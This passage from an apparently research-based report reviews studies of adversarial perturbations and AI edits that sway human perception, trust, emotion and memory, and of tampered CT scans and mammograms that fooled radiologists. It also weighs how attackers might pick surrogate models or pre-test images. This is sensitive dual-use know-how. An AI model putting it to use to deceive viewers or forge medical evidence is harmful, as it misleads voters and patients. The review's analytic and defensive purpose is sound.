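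These averages come from only five recording sites in each animal, but later results are similar. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes extending the work to five macaques and ten networks. Robust models again controlled the neurons consistently, although most of the other networks had predicted responses to ordinary photographs just as well. Reznik and colleagues cite a longer 2026 follow-up by Prince and colleagues, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, as showing stronger control with robust models than with ordinary ones.

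A model can predict a neuron's response well and yet fail to control it. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which the predicted response is a weighted sum of the picture's features, w · x, where x lists the features and w the weights. Some features, especially those involving very fine detail, vary little across natural photographs, so the model's predictions barely suffer if its weights for them are wrong. But someone designing an alteration uses the weights to choose what to change, and so puts effort into exactly the features where the weights are wrong.

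For example, suppose the model's weights consist of a correct part and an error at right angles to it that is three times as long. The model predicts that an alteration following these weights will change the response by an amount proportional to 1² + 3² = 10. Only the correct part affects the real neuron, so the actual change is proportional to 1, a tenth of the prediction. The model may still have passed every test on natural photographs.

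*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that the image changes ordinary models are sensitive to do not transfer even to other network designs, while robust models produce changes that generalise and carry recognisable meaning. Something similar probably applies to perturbations aimed at people, so an attacker can't choose a model to stand in for the human viewer just by checking how well it labels or predicts ordinary pictures.

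More robust training does not always make a model better at steering people. In the experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, the model trained with a budget of 3 was more effective than the one trained with 1. At the same perturbation budget, it was also slightly more effective than the one trained with 10, at least for moving people away from the right answer. Models trained against a cap on each pixel value steered people significantly less than those trained with an ℓ2 budget. Disrupting people also took roughly twice as large a perturbation as disrupting a second copy of the robust model. Robust models are much better guides to human vision than ordinary ones, but still imperfect.

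### Was the viewer fooled, or did the picture change?

If most people say "dog" when shown an altered photograph of a frog, they may be mistaken, or the photograph may now depict a dog, in which case they are right. A perturbation is supposed to leave the original subject in place. An alteration that replaces the subject is a content edit.

A small budget doesn't guarantee that an image still shows the same object. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry. The changes had ℓ2 sizes of 19 and 22. A person who reports seeing a pineapple in the first edited photograph has not been fooled. Yet both changes would fit within the budget of 30 if the photographs were of the usual size and on the same scale.

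Tramèr and colleagues also give a general reason why a better measure of size will not easily fix this. An ideal measure would always place two pictures of the same subject closer together than two pictures of different subjects. With such a measure, anyone could identify the subject of a new picture by finding the closest labelled picture. Building the measure is therefore as hard as solving the recognition problem, so no simple limit on the size of a change guarantees that the subject stays the same.

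They tested this on handwritten digits, using alterations meant to change which digit people read. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of the full brightness range, alterations made by a computer program succeeded on 37% of digits, and alterations made by hand succeeded on 88%. One classifier they examined was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer on 87% of the test digits under any change within this limit. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand, because it kept giving the original answer, as guaranteed, when people now read a different digit.

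Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem with much smaller changes. They attacked their most robust classifier on 10,000 very small photographs, capping the changes at ε = 8, and it misclassified 2,629 of the altered pictures. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 model then labelled those 2,629 pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the pictures no longer showed their original subject.

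In 39% of those 727, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. The researchers call these pictures "deceptive" and the rest "ambiguous", and they argue that tests of classifiers should leave out both kinds because the original label no longer fits. But in the caption to one set of examples, they write that the pictures show "brittleness in human visual perception". If the label no longer fits, the labellers did not misperceive the pictures. The paper contains both interpretations, which suggests that they are hard to keep separate.

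The exact count isn't reliable because there were only three human labellers, all from the research team, and pictures this small are difficult to recognise anyway. Still, people could recognise 72% of the pictures that fooled the machine, so a human check would have caught most of them. It would have missed the correlated errors produced by the deceptive pictures, which made up just under 3% of the full 10,000.

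The strongest perturbations in the experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo probably changed what many of the pictures showed. When the researchers started from random coloured noise instead of a photograph, people named the target 70% of the time. Noise has no subject to misperceive, so the perturbation must have supplied the animal. The researchers add that, for some targets, the method often failed to produce a convincing image from noise. The effect also remained stable up to 800 milliseconds, which fits the idea that people were reporting something that was there.

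But the data can't rule out a mixture, in which a picture may support two readings at once, like the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. In another test, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo perturbed pictures towards two categories together, such as frog and bird, and people's answers often split between the two. A frog picture altered towards dog might likewise contain enough of both animals for the answer to depend on what the viewer expects. To find out, researchers would have to let people look for as long as they wanted and describe the picture in their own words, naming more than one thing if they chose.

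### Why the answer matters for security

If viewers have only misread the picture, the evidence they need is still in it, and more time, a second reader or some training might help them find it. If the manipulation has changed what the picture shows, even a careful reviewer will reach the wrong conclusion. Protection then has to come from outside the picture, for example from the original file, a second photograph of the same scene or a provenance record.

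The distinction also affects what an attacker can gain. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a moderator usually wants an audience to see what it shows. If a perturbation makes the moderator see a different subject, the audience will see a different subject too. This attacker needs an effect that works on the moderator but not on the audience, and the experiment offers no evidence of one.

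Someone submitting false evidence does not have this problem, because they want everyone who sees the picture to believe it. But they have little reason to stay within a budget of 30, because software that regenerates part of an image can insert a false subject without that limit and make it look more natural. The strong perturbations would be useful mainly if the attacker had to keep the file numerically close to the original, for example to pass software that compares the two versions and tolerates small differences.

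For the institution, the correct answer depends on what it asks the reviewer. A moderator may only need to say what a picture depicts, in which case "dog" would be correct. A reviewer who has to say what was in front of the camera has received false evidence, however the dispute about perception is resolved. For that reviewer, the dispute affects which defence could have stopped the attack, but not whether the attack succeeded.

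### Could a better model make the change invisible?

The strong effect has so far required a visible change, but this may partly reflect the limits of current models. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo describe their figures as lower bounds because they searched for effective perturbations with an imperfect model of human vision, and a better model might reveal smaller ones. They also warn that the work could make it easier for malicious people to disrupt others' perception without consent.

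Experiments on monkeys show that very subtle changes to an image can strongly affect brain activity. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. On the first day, they measured how typically about ten recording sites responded to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust model to these responses and used it to design perturbations for photographs that had not been used to fit it. Each perturbation was designed to raise the activity of one site, or a chosen combination of sites, without affecting the others. The next day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed photographs.

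In one experiment, a site that produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes per second for unaltered photographs averaged 514 for the perturbed versions. Activity at two other sites also rose sharply, although at one of them it stayed within its natural range. Across experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible.

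This does not yet show that an image can change a person's judgement without their noticing, because Gaziv and colleagues did not test what the monkeys perceived or whether their decisions changed. They suggest that many different patterns of activity may correspond to the same perception, which would explain how a photograph could look the same to the researchers while driving the neurons so strongly. They speculate that such activity might also influence connected areas, such as the amygdala, without disturbing normal vision. If so, an altered image could affect viewers without changing what they report seeing, but no experiment has shown this.

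The researchers also needed implanted electrodes and thousands of measurements from each animal, which somebody trying to mislead a stranger would not have. They had to compute a new perturbation for every photograph, and their model predicted that a single pattern added to all photographs would have no useful effect. Even with these measurements, they controlled the neurons less precisely than the model predicted.

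### Predicting a particular viewer

An attacker without brain recordings has to rely on a model to predict how people will answer. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo could perturb 100 photographs in under five minutes on one graphics processor, but it is harder to know which pictures will work. At a 60% success rate, about four in ten answers are not the ones the attacker wanted. That may be acceptable to someone who can submit many pictures, but not to someone for whom one failure leads to an investigation.

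A model's confidence does not reliably predict how people will classify an image. Reznik and colleagues built images to make pairs of robust models disagree, and none of the four models predicted people's choices on them reliably better than chance. The models failed even on images that people did not find confusing. Their agreement with people ranged from 45% to 55% on images that all ten viewers classified the same way, and from 48% to 53% when participants said they were certain.

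Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one of the four models, and that model scored between 85% and 88%. A model that captured human judgement would therefore have scored clearly higher than the others, but none did.

These results seem to conflict with the 60% success rate because the two experiments selected their pictures differently. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed photographs by a limited amount so that one robust model would classify them as a dog. Reznik and colleagues searched for images that one robust model classified wrongly with high confidence, using another robust model's classification as the correct answer, which is the hardest possible test. When they tested each of the four models on images designed to make the other models disagree, agreement with people rose to between 65% and 72%. A sensible attacker would look for pictures on which many models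 agree and would probably do better than chance, but how much better is unknown.

An attacker may not gain much by waiting for more robust models. Robust training controls a model's answers only near natural photographs, and it doesn't directly teach the model where the boundaries between categories should lie further away. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models, and those with better scores on standard robustness tests were no closer to human judgement.

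A more dependable method is to test the picture on people first. In the same experiment, the majority answer of nine other viewers predicted an individual's choice far better than any of the models did. Testing would be slow for large numbers of pictures, and the test viewers would have to resemble the target, because nine members of the public may be a poor guide to how a radiologist will read a scan.

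Another possibility is to model one particular viewer. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits that people read differently, such as a shape that some see as a 3 and others as a 5. They collected usable answers from 246 people and adjusted a network to match each person. These individual networks predicted people's answers about 5% more accurately than a network adjusted to the whole group, and the predictions improved for all but five participants.

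The researchers then tried to steer individuals. Eighteen people each answered 500 questions in a laboratory, and the researchers used the answers to fit a personal model for each person. For each of 18 pairs, the models helped generate about 180 new digits, designed so that one person would read one number and the other would read another. The share of digits that split a pair between the two intended numbers rose by only about 3% compared with the first round. Among the digits that split a pair, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%.

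These digits were ambiguous from the start and had no original subject to preserve, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether someone looking at a clear photograph could be steered. It does show that differences between viewers are regular enough for a model to learn and exploit, at least slightly. An outsider would rarely have 500 answers from the reviewer they wanted to mislead, but an institution that logs its reviewers' decisions may have many more.

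## Can altered images change trust, emotion or choice, and so spread misinformation?

Some altered images can change what people choose, feel and remember, but the good evidence for this comes from visible alterations. The evidence on perturbations so far covers only judgements about objects, such as whether an omelette looks cat-like.

Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that an altered photograph could make a politician seem more or less trustworthy, but they did not test this. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues wrote that they had not directly tested any practical consequences of their findings. Their results suggest that a perturbation might make a politician look slightly more like a cat, but they left open whether one could target a quality such as trustworthiness. No experiment published since then seems to have tried this on people.

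Such an experiment looks feasible because models of first impressions already exist. *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, a 2022 paper in PNAS, presents one whose accuracy in predicting impressions of faces approaches the level of agreement between human raters. Until somebody runs the experiment, the closest evidence comes from larger alterations.

### Faces that look more trustworthy

Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions*, built software that edits a photograph to make a face seem more or less trustworthy, dominant or attractive. The software converts the photograph into a list of numbers, shifts those numbers in a direction associated with the chosen impression, and uses an image generator to redraw the face from them. Training penalised changes that would turn the face into somebody else's. The person usually stays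 recognisable, but because the software redraws features, the result is closer to a content edit than to a perturbation.

In a study with 54 participants, most raters saw the intended change in trustworthiness in 52% of the pairs made from real photographs. In 24% of the pairs, most saw the opposite change. For the rest, raters saw no difference or disagreed. The edits worked better for dominance (67% intended, 14% opposite) and attractiveness (65% and 18%) than for trustworthiness, the quality in the 2018 warning.

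In early versions of the edits, faces made to look more trustworthy also tended to look younger, which the team suspected was due to photographs of children in the training data. Voters who know a politician's face might notice such a change. In a second study, participants agreed that the edited face was still the same person in 86% of the trustworthiness pairs but only 60% of the dominance pairs.

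A better first impression may not change how someone votes. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, came closer to testing this by blending voters' own faces into photographs of candidates. According to Stanford's news report, the first experiment took place about a week before the 2004 US presidential election and divided 240 potential voters into three groups. One group saw unaltered pictures of George W. Bush and John Kerry, and favoured Bush by 46% to 44%. For the other two groups, the researchers blended each participant's face with a candidate's, using Bush's for one group and Kerry's for the other. The blend was 40% voter and 60% candidate, which they judged strong enough to have an effect but too subtle for anyone to notice consciously.

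Bailenson and colleagues ran three studies over three years, with more than 1,000 voters, and concluded that people base their votes partly on facial similarity, even in high-profile elections. Their work is the best available evidence that an unnoticed alteration can affect political preferences. However, the alteration was very different from a perturbation, since two-fifths of the face came from another person and the researchers needed a photograph of every voter. The first experiment was also small. If its groups were equal, each had 80 people, and chance alone could move a candidate's share in one group by about 11 percentage points either way.

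Synthetic faces raise a different problem, because there is no real person to misjudge. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research in which people often mistook AI-generated faces for real ones and sometimes judged them more trustworthy. In a 2024 conference poster, Long and co-authors report showing 817 US adults either AI-generated portraits of real people or professional headshots. The AI portraits looked better to participants, and using AI did not reduce trust in the person shown. These findings suggest that synthetic faces could help make a fake account look respectable, but they don't show that such images could change how voters see a face they already know.

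### Restyled photographs and choice

Cherep and colleagues measured choices directly, after editing how products, houses, hotels and job candidates were presented in pictures. Their software starts with a plain instruction to make a picture more appealing. In the most elaborate of their three methods, AI judges compare two edited versions and say which they prefer and why. A language model uses these comments to rewrite the instruction that produced the losing version, and an image editor follows the new instruction to make several more versions. The best of these is then compared with the previous winner. The process stops when the judges' votes are almost evenly split, or after 30 rounds. People play no part in this process, so any effect on them means that the AI judges' preferences carry over to people.

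The researchers recruited 154 people for their human experiments. In the main one, participants chose between two pictures at a time. The table shows how often they picked each version across all its pairings. If they had no preference, the rate would be 50%.

| How the software improved the picture | Original | After one edit | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the instruction after a critic's comments | 30% | 62% | 62% |
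| Keeping a new version only if it beat the current best | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| Competition between two versions | 29% | 59% | 66% |

Edited pictures beat the originals about 70% of the time, a far larger shift than the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found with their smallest perturbations. A single edit produced most of this shift, and later rounds produced a clear further gain with only one of the three methods. A seller could therefore get most of the benefit by asking an ordinary image editor for a more attractive photograph.

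Not all of this is manipulation. The edits gave hotel rooms warmer light, plants and more luxurious furniture, and put job candidates in formal business clothes. Better furniture is a sensible reason to choose a room, if the room really has it. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits add real value, and that it is hard to tell how much of the shift is rational. Presentation clearly accounted for some of the shift, because people's preference for the final version fell when software evened out the irrelevant visual differences between two pictures. A real customer would also see prices and reviews, which might weaken the effect further.

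Political campaigns and their supporters already restyle footage. *Thirst Traps and Quick Cuts* reports an experiment on stylised TikTok videos of politicians. One style made the politicians seem more attractive. Another, which made them look tough, improved overall ratings of Donald Trump but not of Joe Biden. The effect of a style can evidently depend on the politician, so an average effect measured with images of hotel rooms is a poor guide to the effect in an election.

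### Emotion

Gaziv and colleagues, discussed in the last section, speculated that subtle perturbations might influence the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) tested whether images designed by software could influence it, but their images were not subtle. They used models fitted to brain scans from eight people to predict how strongly the amygdala would respond to a picture. Their program started with 65 photographs that were predicted to have almost no effect. It repeatedly adjusted a numerical description of each photograph to raise or lower the predicted response, and an image generator then drew the result.

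Six new volunteers viewed 325 images twice each in a scanner, 65 in each of five sets: images designed to raise the response, images designed to lower it, and ordinary photographs that the models predicted would have a high, low or near-zero effect. The images designed to raise the response produced a higher one than the near-zero photographs, but no higher than the ordinary photographs predicted to have a high effect. The images designed to lower the response had no clear effect.

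The successful images mostly showed human faces with strong expressions, such as open-mouthed smiles. Chen and colleagues' method therefore changed a picture's content until it showed something emotional. A propagandist who wanted that reaction could choose an emotional photograph without using brain scans. The researchers also averaged the six people's responses before comparing images, so the result is better evidence about these images than about viewers in general. In addition, an amygdala response doesn't establish what a person felt.

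In one experiment in *MindPilot* (2026), participants rated how pleasant each picture made them feel, from 0 to 1, and the software used each rating to choose or generate the next picture. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. Because this method needs the viewer's ratings, it is more like a feed that learns what somebody enjoys than a hidden signal in a photograph. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) instead concerns edits meant to make emotional pictures calmer.

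Some impressive figures in this field don't involve human viewers. Zhan, Gu and Fang (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing*, report that their editor produced the requested emotion in 91.75% of 400 cases. A classifier judged the emotions, and the researchers selected the 400 cases after the fact. Earlier experiments on perturbations give good reason not to treat a classifier's judgement as a measure of human reactions.

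The same paper describes an older study in which participants reinterpreted unpleasant photographs in a more positive way. Their negative feelings decreased, although the photographs stayed the same. In one example, women are crying outside a church, and the viewer may take the scene for a funeral or a wedding. A misleading caption could exploit the same ambiguity without altering the image.

### False memories from edited photographs

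The clearest evidence that altered images can spread false beliefs comes from research on memory. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people in the United States 24 photographs, including news pictures, holiday views and a wedding. Participants had two minutes to look through them and then played Pac-Man for another two. Next, they saw a second set, which depended on the group they were in:

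- the same photographs again
- the photographs with AI edits to 12 of them
- five-second AI-generated videos made from the unedited photographs
- videos made from the edited set

Each group had 50 people. The content edits added something to the scene (such as a military vehicle), removed something (such as signs of melting ice) or changed something (such as a woman's expression). Participants then answered a question about each *original* photograph, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a false memory.

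People who saw the same photographs twice had an average of 2.3 false memories out of a possible 12. Those who saw edited photographs averaged 3.8, and those who saw videos of edited photographs averaged 4.6. People who saw videos of unedited photographs averaged 2.8, not clearly different from the first group. The edits alone raised the share of wrong answers from about 19% to 31%. People who saw videos of edited photographs were also about 19% more confident in their false memories than the first group was in theirs.

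These effects are much larger than any found with small perturbations. They occurred even though every participant knew that the second set of pictures had gone through a filter, and the pictures were labelled "AI-enhanced image". Because all four groups saw the label, the experiment can't show whether it helped, but the label did not prevent the errors. Familiarity with AI filters and scepticism towards official information made no significant difference.

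"False memory" may be too strong a term for some of the answers. Someone who had forgotten whether the bride was smiling could have relied on the version they saw more recently, without remembering it vividly. Participants were also tested within minutes, so the results don't show whether the errors would last. They had no personal connection to the scenes, though older research suggests that such a connection doesn't necessarily protect people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study in which half the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake photograph from their own childhood. That study also used three interviews with guided imagery, so the photograph wasn't the only influence.

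Participants in the 2024 experiment saw the added military vehicle correctly but later attributed it to the original scene. This matters for misinformation because their mistake did not require them to misperceive anything.

### Does a tiny bias matter when millions of people see it?

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that even a weak effect on each person might matter, because software could alter pictures automatically and on a very large scale. They compare the effect with priming, in which something a person has just seen influences a later judgement without their knowing why. This comparison is somewhat weak support for their argument, because other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known priming results.

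They also write that a weak individual effect can be "reliable" across a population. This is true in the statistical sense that the average will show a bias if enough people take part. But the effect can still be too small to change anything, and a two-point shift in a forced choice does not mean that people's opinions have shifted by two points.

Suppose a viewer forms an impression of each picture, random noise blurs both impressions equally, and the viewer picks whichever seems stronger. A perturbation then has to strengthen one impression by only about 0.07 standard deviations of the noise to raise the predicted rate of choosing that picture from 50% to 52%. A voter choosing between two candidates has far more information to use than someone comparing two near-identical pictures.

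Now suppose that a perturbation could affect trust by the same amount, and that the impression carried over fully into voting. If voters' preferences between two candidates follow a bell curve centred on indifference, a small shift changes only the votes of people who were almost undecided:

share of votes changed ≈ 0.4 × (shift in preference ÷ standard deviation of preferences).

Nobody has measured how the noise in judging a photograph compares with the spread of political preferences. The perturbation would change about 6 votes in 10,000 if the noise were a fiftieth as large as the spread, and nearly 60 if it were a fifth as large. Some elections are closer than that, so the population argument is not absurd.

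The calculation is generous, though, because it assumes that a perturbation can affect trust, which nobody has shown. The bias would also have to persist when people see one photograph on its own, after a platform has resized and compressed it, and then last until polling day despite everything else people see and learn about the candidate. If the opposing campaign did the same, the two effects might largely cancel out.

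Political campaigns do pay for advertisements that have small effects. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describes a study in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. A conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in earlier tests, which implies that an advertisement typically moves people by about one point. These figures measure preferences between candidates, so researchers would have to measure the same preferences after showing people a perturbed photograph before claiming a similar effect.

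### What an ordinary fake already offers

A propagandist would also compare a perturbation with other ways to mislead people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on an Irish experiment with political deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people. The deepfakes, made by an undergraduate student, reduced viewers' willingness to vote for the targeted politicians, but they were not consistently more effective than the same false claims in plain text. If a convincing deepfake often adds little to a written lie, a perturbation that slightly biases how people see a genuine photograph is unlikely to add more.

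A propagandist can also use a written claim to state exactly what they want people to believe, for example that a minister took a bribe. A perturbation can't convey that accusation and might at best make the minister seem less trustworthy. It would be easier to create a bad impression by choosing an unflattering photograph, which requires no software.

A perturbation would have the advantage of giving opponents little to refute. A fact-checker who compared the photograph with the event would find that the event happened and that the right people were in the picture. This might appeal to a publisher of many genuine photographs who wants to influence readers over a long period without risking an obvious forgery. But such a publisher can already influence readers by choosing which photographs to run and how to crop them, so the perturbation would have to add to that influence.

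Political images don't always need to deceive people to influence them. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes cartoonish AI advertisements for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, that worked more like memes than deepfakes. The article also describes people assuming that content is fake until somebody proves otherwise. Obvious fabrications are enough to cause that kind of doubt, which can spread even if few people believe any particular fake.

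### Would the EU's ban on manipulation apply?

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, meaning ones that work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

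The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. They explain how the Commission reads the law but do not bind the courts. For the ban to apply, all the conditions must be met together, and there must be a plausible link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed.

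A small perturbation could plausibly count as subliminal. Elsayed and Mozer explain their results by saying that people can act on visual signals too weak to notice. A lawyer might still dispute whether the ban covers someone who uses an AI system to alter a photograph and then posts it, since the photograph is not itself an AI system. This objection would be much weaker if a platform's own software perturbed the pictures it showed to users.

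The later conditions are harder to meet. With a bias of two percentage points, it would be almost impossible to show that the perturbation had changed any particular person's decision. The law mentions groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could try to rely on the combined effect on many people. The regulator would then need evidence that the perturbation had changed real decisions, which no experiment has yet provided, and would have to explain why the result was a significant harm. A slightly different election result does not fit easily with the kinds of harm that the guidelines emphasise, even if it matters greatly to the public.

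The ban fits some content edits better. A fabricated image that persuaded people to hand over their savings would involve deception, a changed decision and financial loss. The ban usually won't cover presentation edits in advertising because, according to the Act's introductory text, common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

Axios reports that the United States has essentially no federal legislation on political AI content, while many states require labels on potentially deceptive deepfakes. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI advertisement that allegedly lacked such a label. The Republican candidate replied that the advertisement was satire. The dispute began because people could see that the advertisement was artificial. A perturbation too small to notice would be much less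 likely to prompt a complaint.

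## Could an altered scan mislead a radiologist?

An altered scan can mislead a radiologist if someone has added or removed signs of disease. In the best-known experiment, radiologists accepted almost every fabricated lung cancer as real. Only a few small studies have tested perturbations on doctors. They used changes designed to fool software, and most of the doctors' readings stayed the same.

### Lung cancers added and removed

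Mirsky and colleagues hired three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to read 100 CT scans of lungs. The radiologists read the first 80 without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Software had added cancer to 30 of these 80 scans and removed it from another 30. The other 20 were unaltered, and half of them showed real cancer. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan.

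The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and called 94% of those with removed tumours healthy, although the paper's patient-by-patient counts give 90% for the removals. On the unaltered scans, the same radiologists recognised 29 of 30 cancers and raised no false alarms, so carelessness doesn't explain these errors. They agreed that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed some follow-up. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near one removed tumour.

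Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for tampering in the last 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had tumours added and 87% of those whose scans had tumours removed. Each figure comes from only 15 readings (three radiologists and five patients), so chance could have moved it by about 20 percentage points either way.

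The warning seems to have helped more with added tumours than with removed ones, probably because a suspicious radiologist can examine a tumour closely, but a removed tumour leaves nothing to draw their attention. The warning also made radiologists doubt genuine anatomy. One reported a removed tumour at four of ten places where there had never been one.

These results depended on good software. When the researchers pasted tumours from other patients into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and didn't match the surrounding noise. In 2019, avoiding such flaws required networks trained specially for the task. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors controlled by written instructions can now add or remove lesions convincingly in genuine scans. They built a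 collection of these edits, covering 19 conditions, to train detection software.

### Altered mammograms

The earliest of these experiments used mammograms and had mixed results. Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, trained networks to turn images of healthy breasts into images of cancerous ones, and the reverse. Three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer and judged whether a computer had modified it.

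The researchers scored each radiologist's cancer ratings by AUC, the chance that the radiologist would rate a randomly chosen cancer image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect radiologist would score 1. For modified images, the correct answer was the original patient's diagnosis. With very small images (256 pixels on a side), one radiologist's score fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while the other two did about as well as before.

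In a second test, the images had about three times as many pixels. All three radiologists now did worse on the modified images, scoring 0.59 to 0.69 compared with 0.77 to 0.84 on the originals. But the software had left grid-like marks, and the radiologists, who by then knew roughly what to look for, could pick out the modified images almost perfectly. Becker and colleagues concluded that the technology was not yet good enough to make an attack an imminent threat.

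Three years later, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) made more convincing edits at a much higher resolution. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, they added cancerous tissue to mammograms or removed it, and tested the results on diagnostic software they had built. The software had classified 363 of the original images correctly, and the edits changed its classification in 69.1% of these cases. Removing cancer changed the classification of 42 of 44 images, and adding it changed the classification of 209 of 319.

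Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and labelled each one real, not real or impossible to tell. They spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. These figures don't measure the effect on diagnosis, because the radiologists were not asked whether a patient had cancer. Zhou and colleagues leave that question for later research.

Each radiologist then studied 100 training examples that showed an original image, its altered version and the difference between them, without further explanation. Afterwards, they judged 440 new images.

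| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, then 30% | 94%, then 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, then 65% | 65%, then 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, then 51% | 100%, then 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, then 70% | 94%, then 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44%, then 27% | 61%, then 65% |

After training, only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years caught more altered images but also rejected about half of the real ones, so had probably just become more suspicious. Training seems to have confused the least experienced radiologist, who then judged only 46% of all the images correctly. Zhou and colleagues still consider training promising and argue that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms, though that depends on how many there would be.

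### X-rays of patients who do not exist

Synthetic X-rays give a better idea of how often radiologists become suspicious without a prompt. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study led by Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. The study involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. One set of X-rays covered several parts of the body and included fakes generated by ChatGPT. The other contained chest X-rays, with fakes from RoentGen, a model designed to generate them.

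At first, the radiologists only rated the technical quality of the images in the ChatGPT set. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% said some images were AI-generated. Once they knew there were fakes, they told real from synthetic images with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. Tordjman said the fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

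Wang and colleagues tested four radiologists, who did worse even though they knew they had to identify synthetic images. They recognised as synthetic 56% of the chest X-rays that image models had generated from text alone, but only 34% of those generated from text and a real, normal X-ray. The latter images kept the real X-ray's anatomy and texture.

The same radiologists wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays synthetic. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 at a hospital is fake. For every 10,000 X-rays, a radiologist with these error rates would flag about 760 genuine ones and have only a 34% to 56% chance of catching the fake. In practice, radiologists would probably raise fewer false alarms than in an experiment where four-fifths of the images were synthetic, but then they would probably miss more fakes too.

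### Missing a fake and misreading a scan

Failing to spot an altered scan is a different mistake from misreading what it shows, and the experiment by Becker and colleagues contains examples of each without the other. With the small images, two radiologists couldn't tell which ones the software had modified, but their cancer ratings were no less accurate. With the larger images, all three recognised the modified ones but still rated cancer less accurately. A radiologist who knows that an image was altered still doesn't know what the original showed, but does have a reason to order another scan.

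Skill at reading scans offers little protection against false evidence. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists diagnosed both real and synthetic X-rays, and diagnostic agreement was similar, at 0.55 for real images and 0.59 for synthetic ones. In a separate task, the radiologists identified 74% of the synthetic images as fake. They could apparently read a synthetic X-ray much as they would a real one, so a good radiologist would report whatever injury the fake showed.

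For this reason, the detection rates from the mammogram and X-ray experiments don't show how often fakes would cause a misdiagnosis. A radiologist might accept a fake as real without doing harm if it shows a condition the patient really has. The lung scan experiment is stronger evidence because the radiologists made diagnoses, which the researchers could compare with each patient's original scan. Perturbations, by contrast, would have to make the radiologist misread the scan.

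### Perturbations tested on doctors

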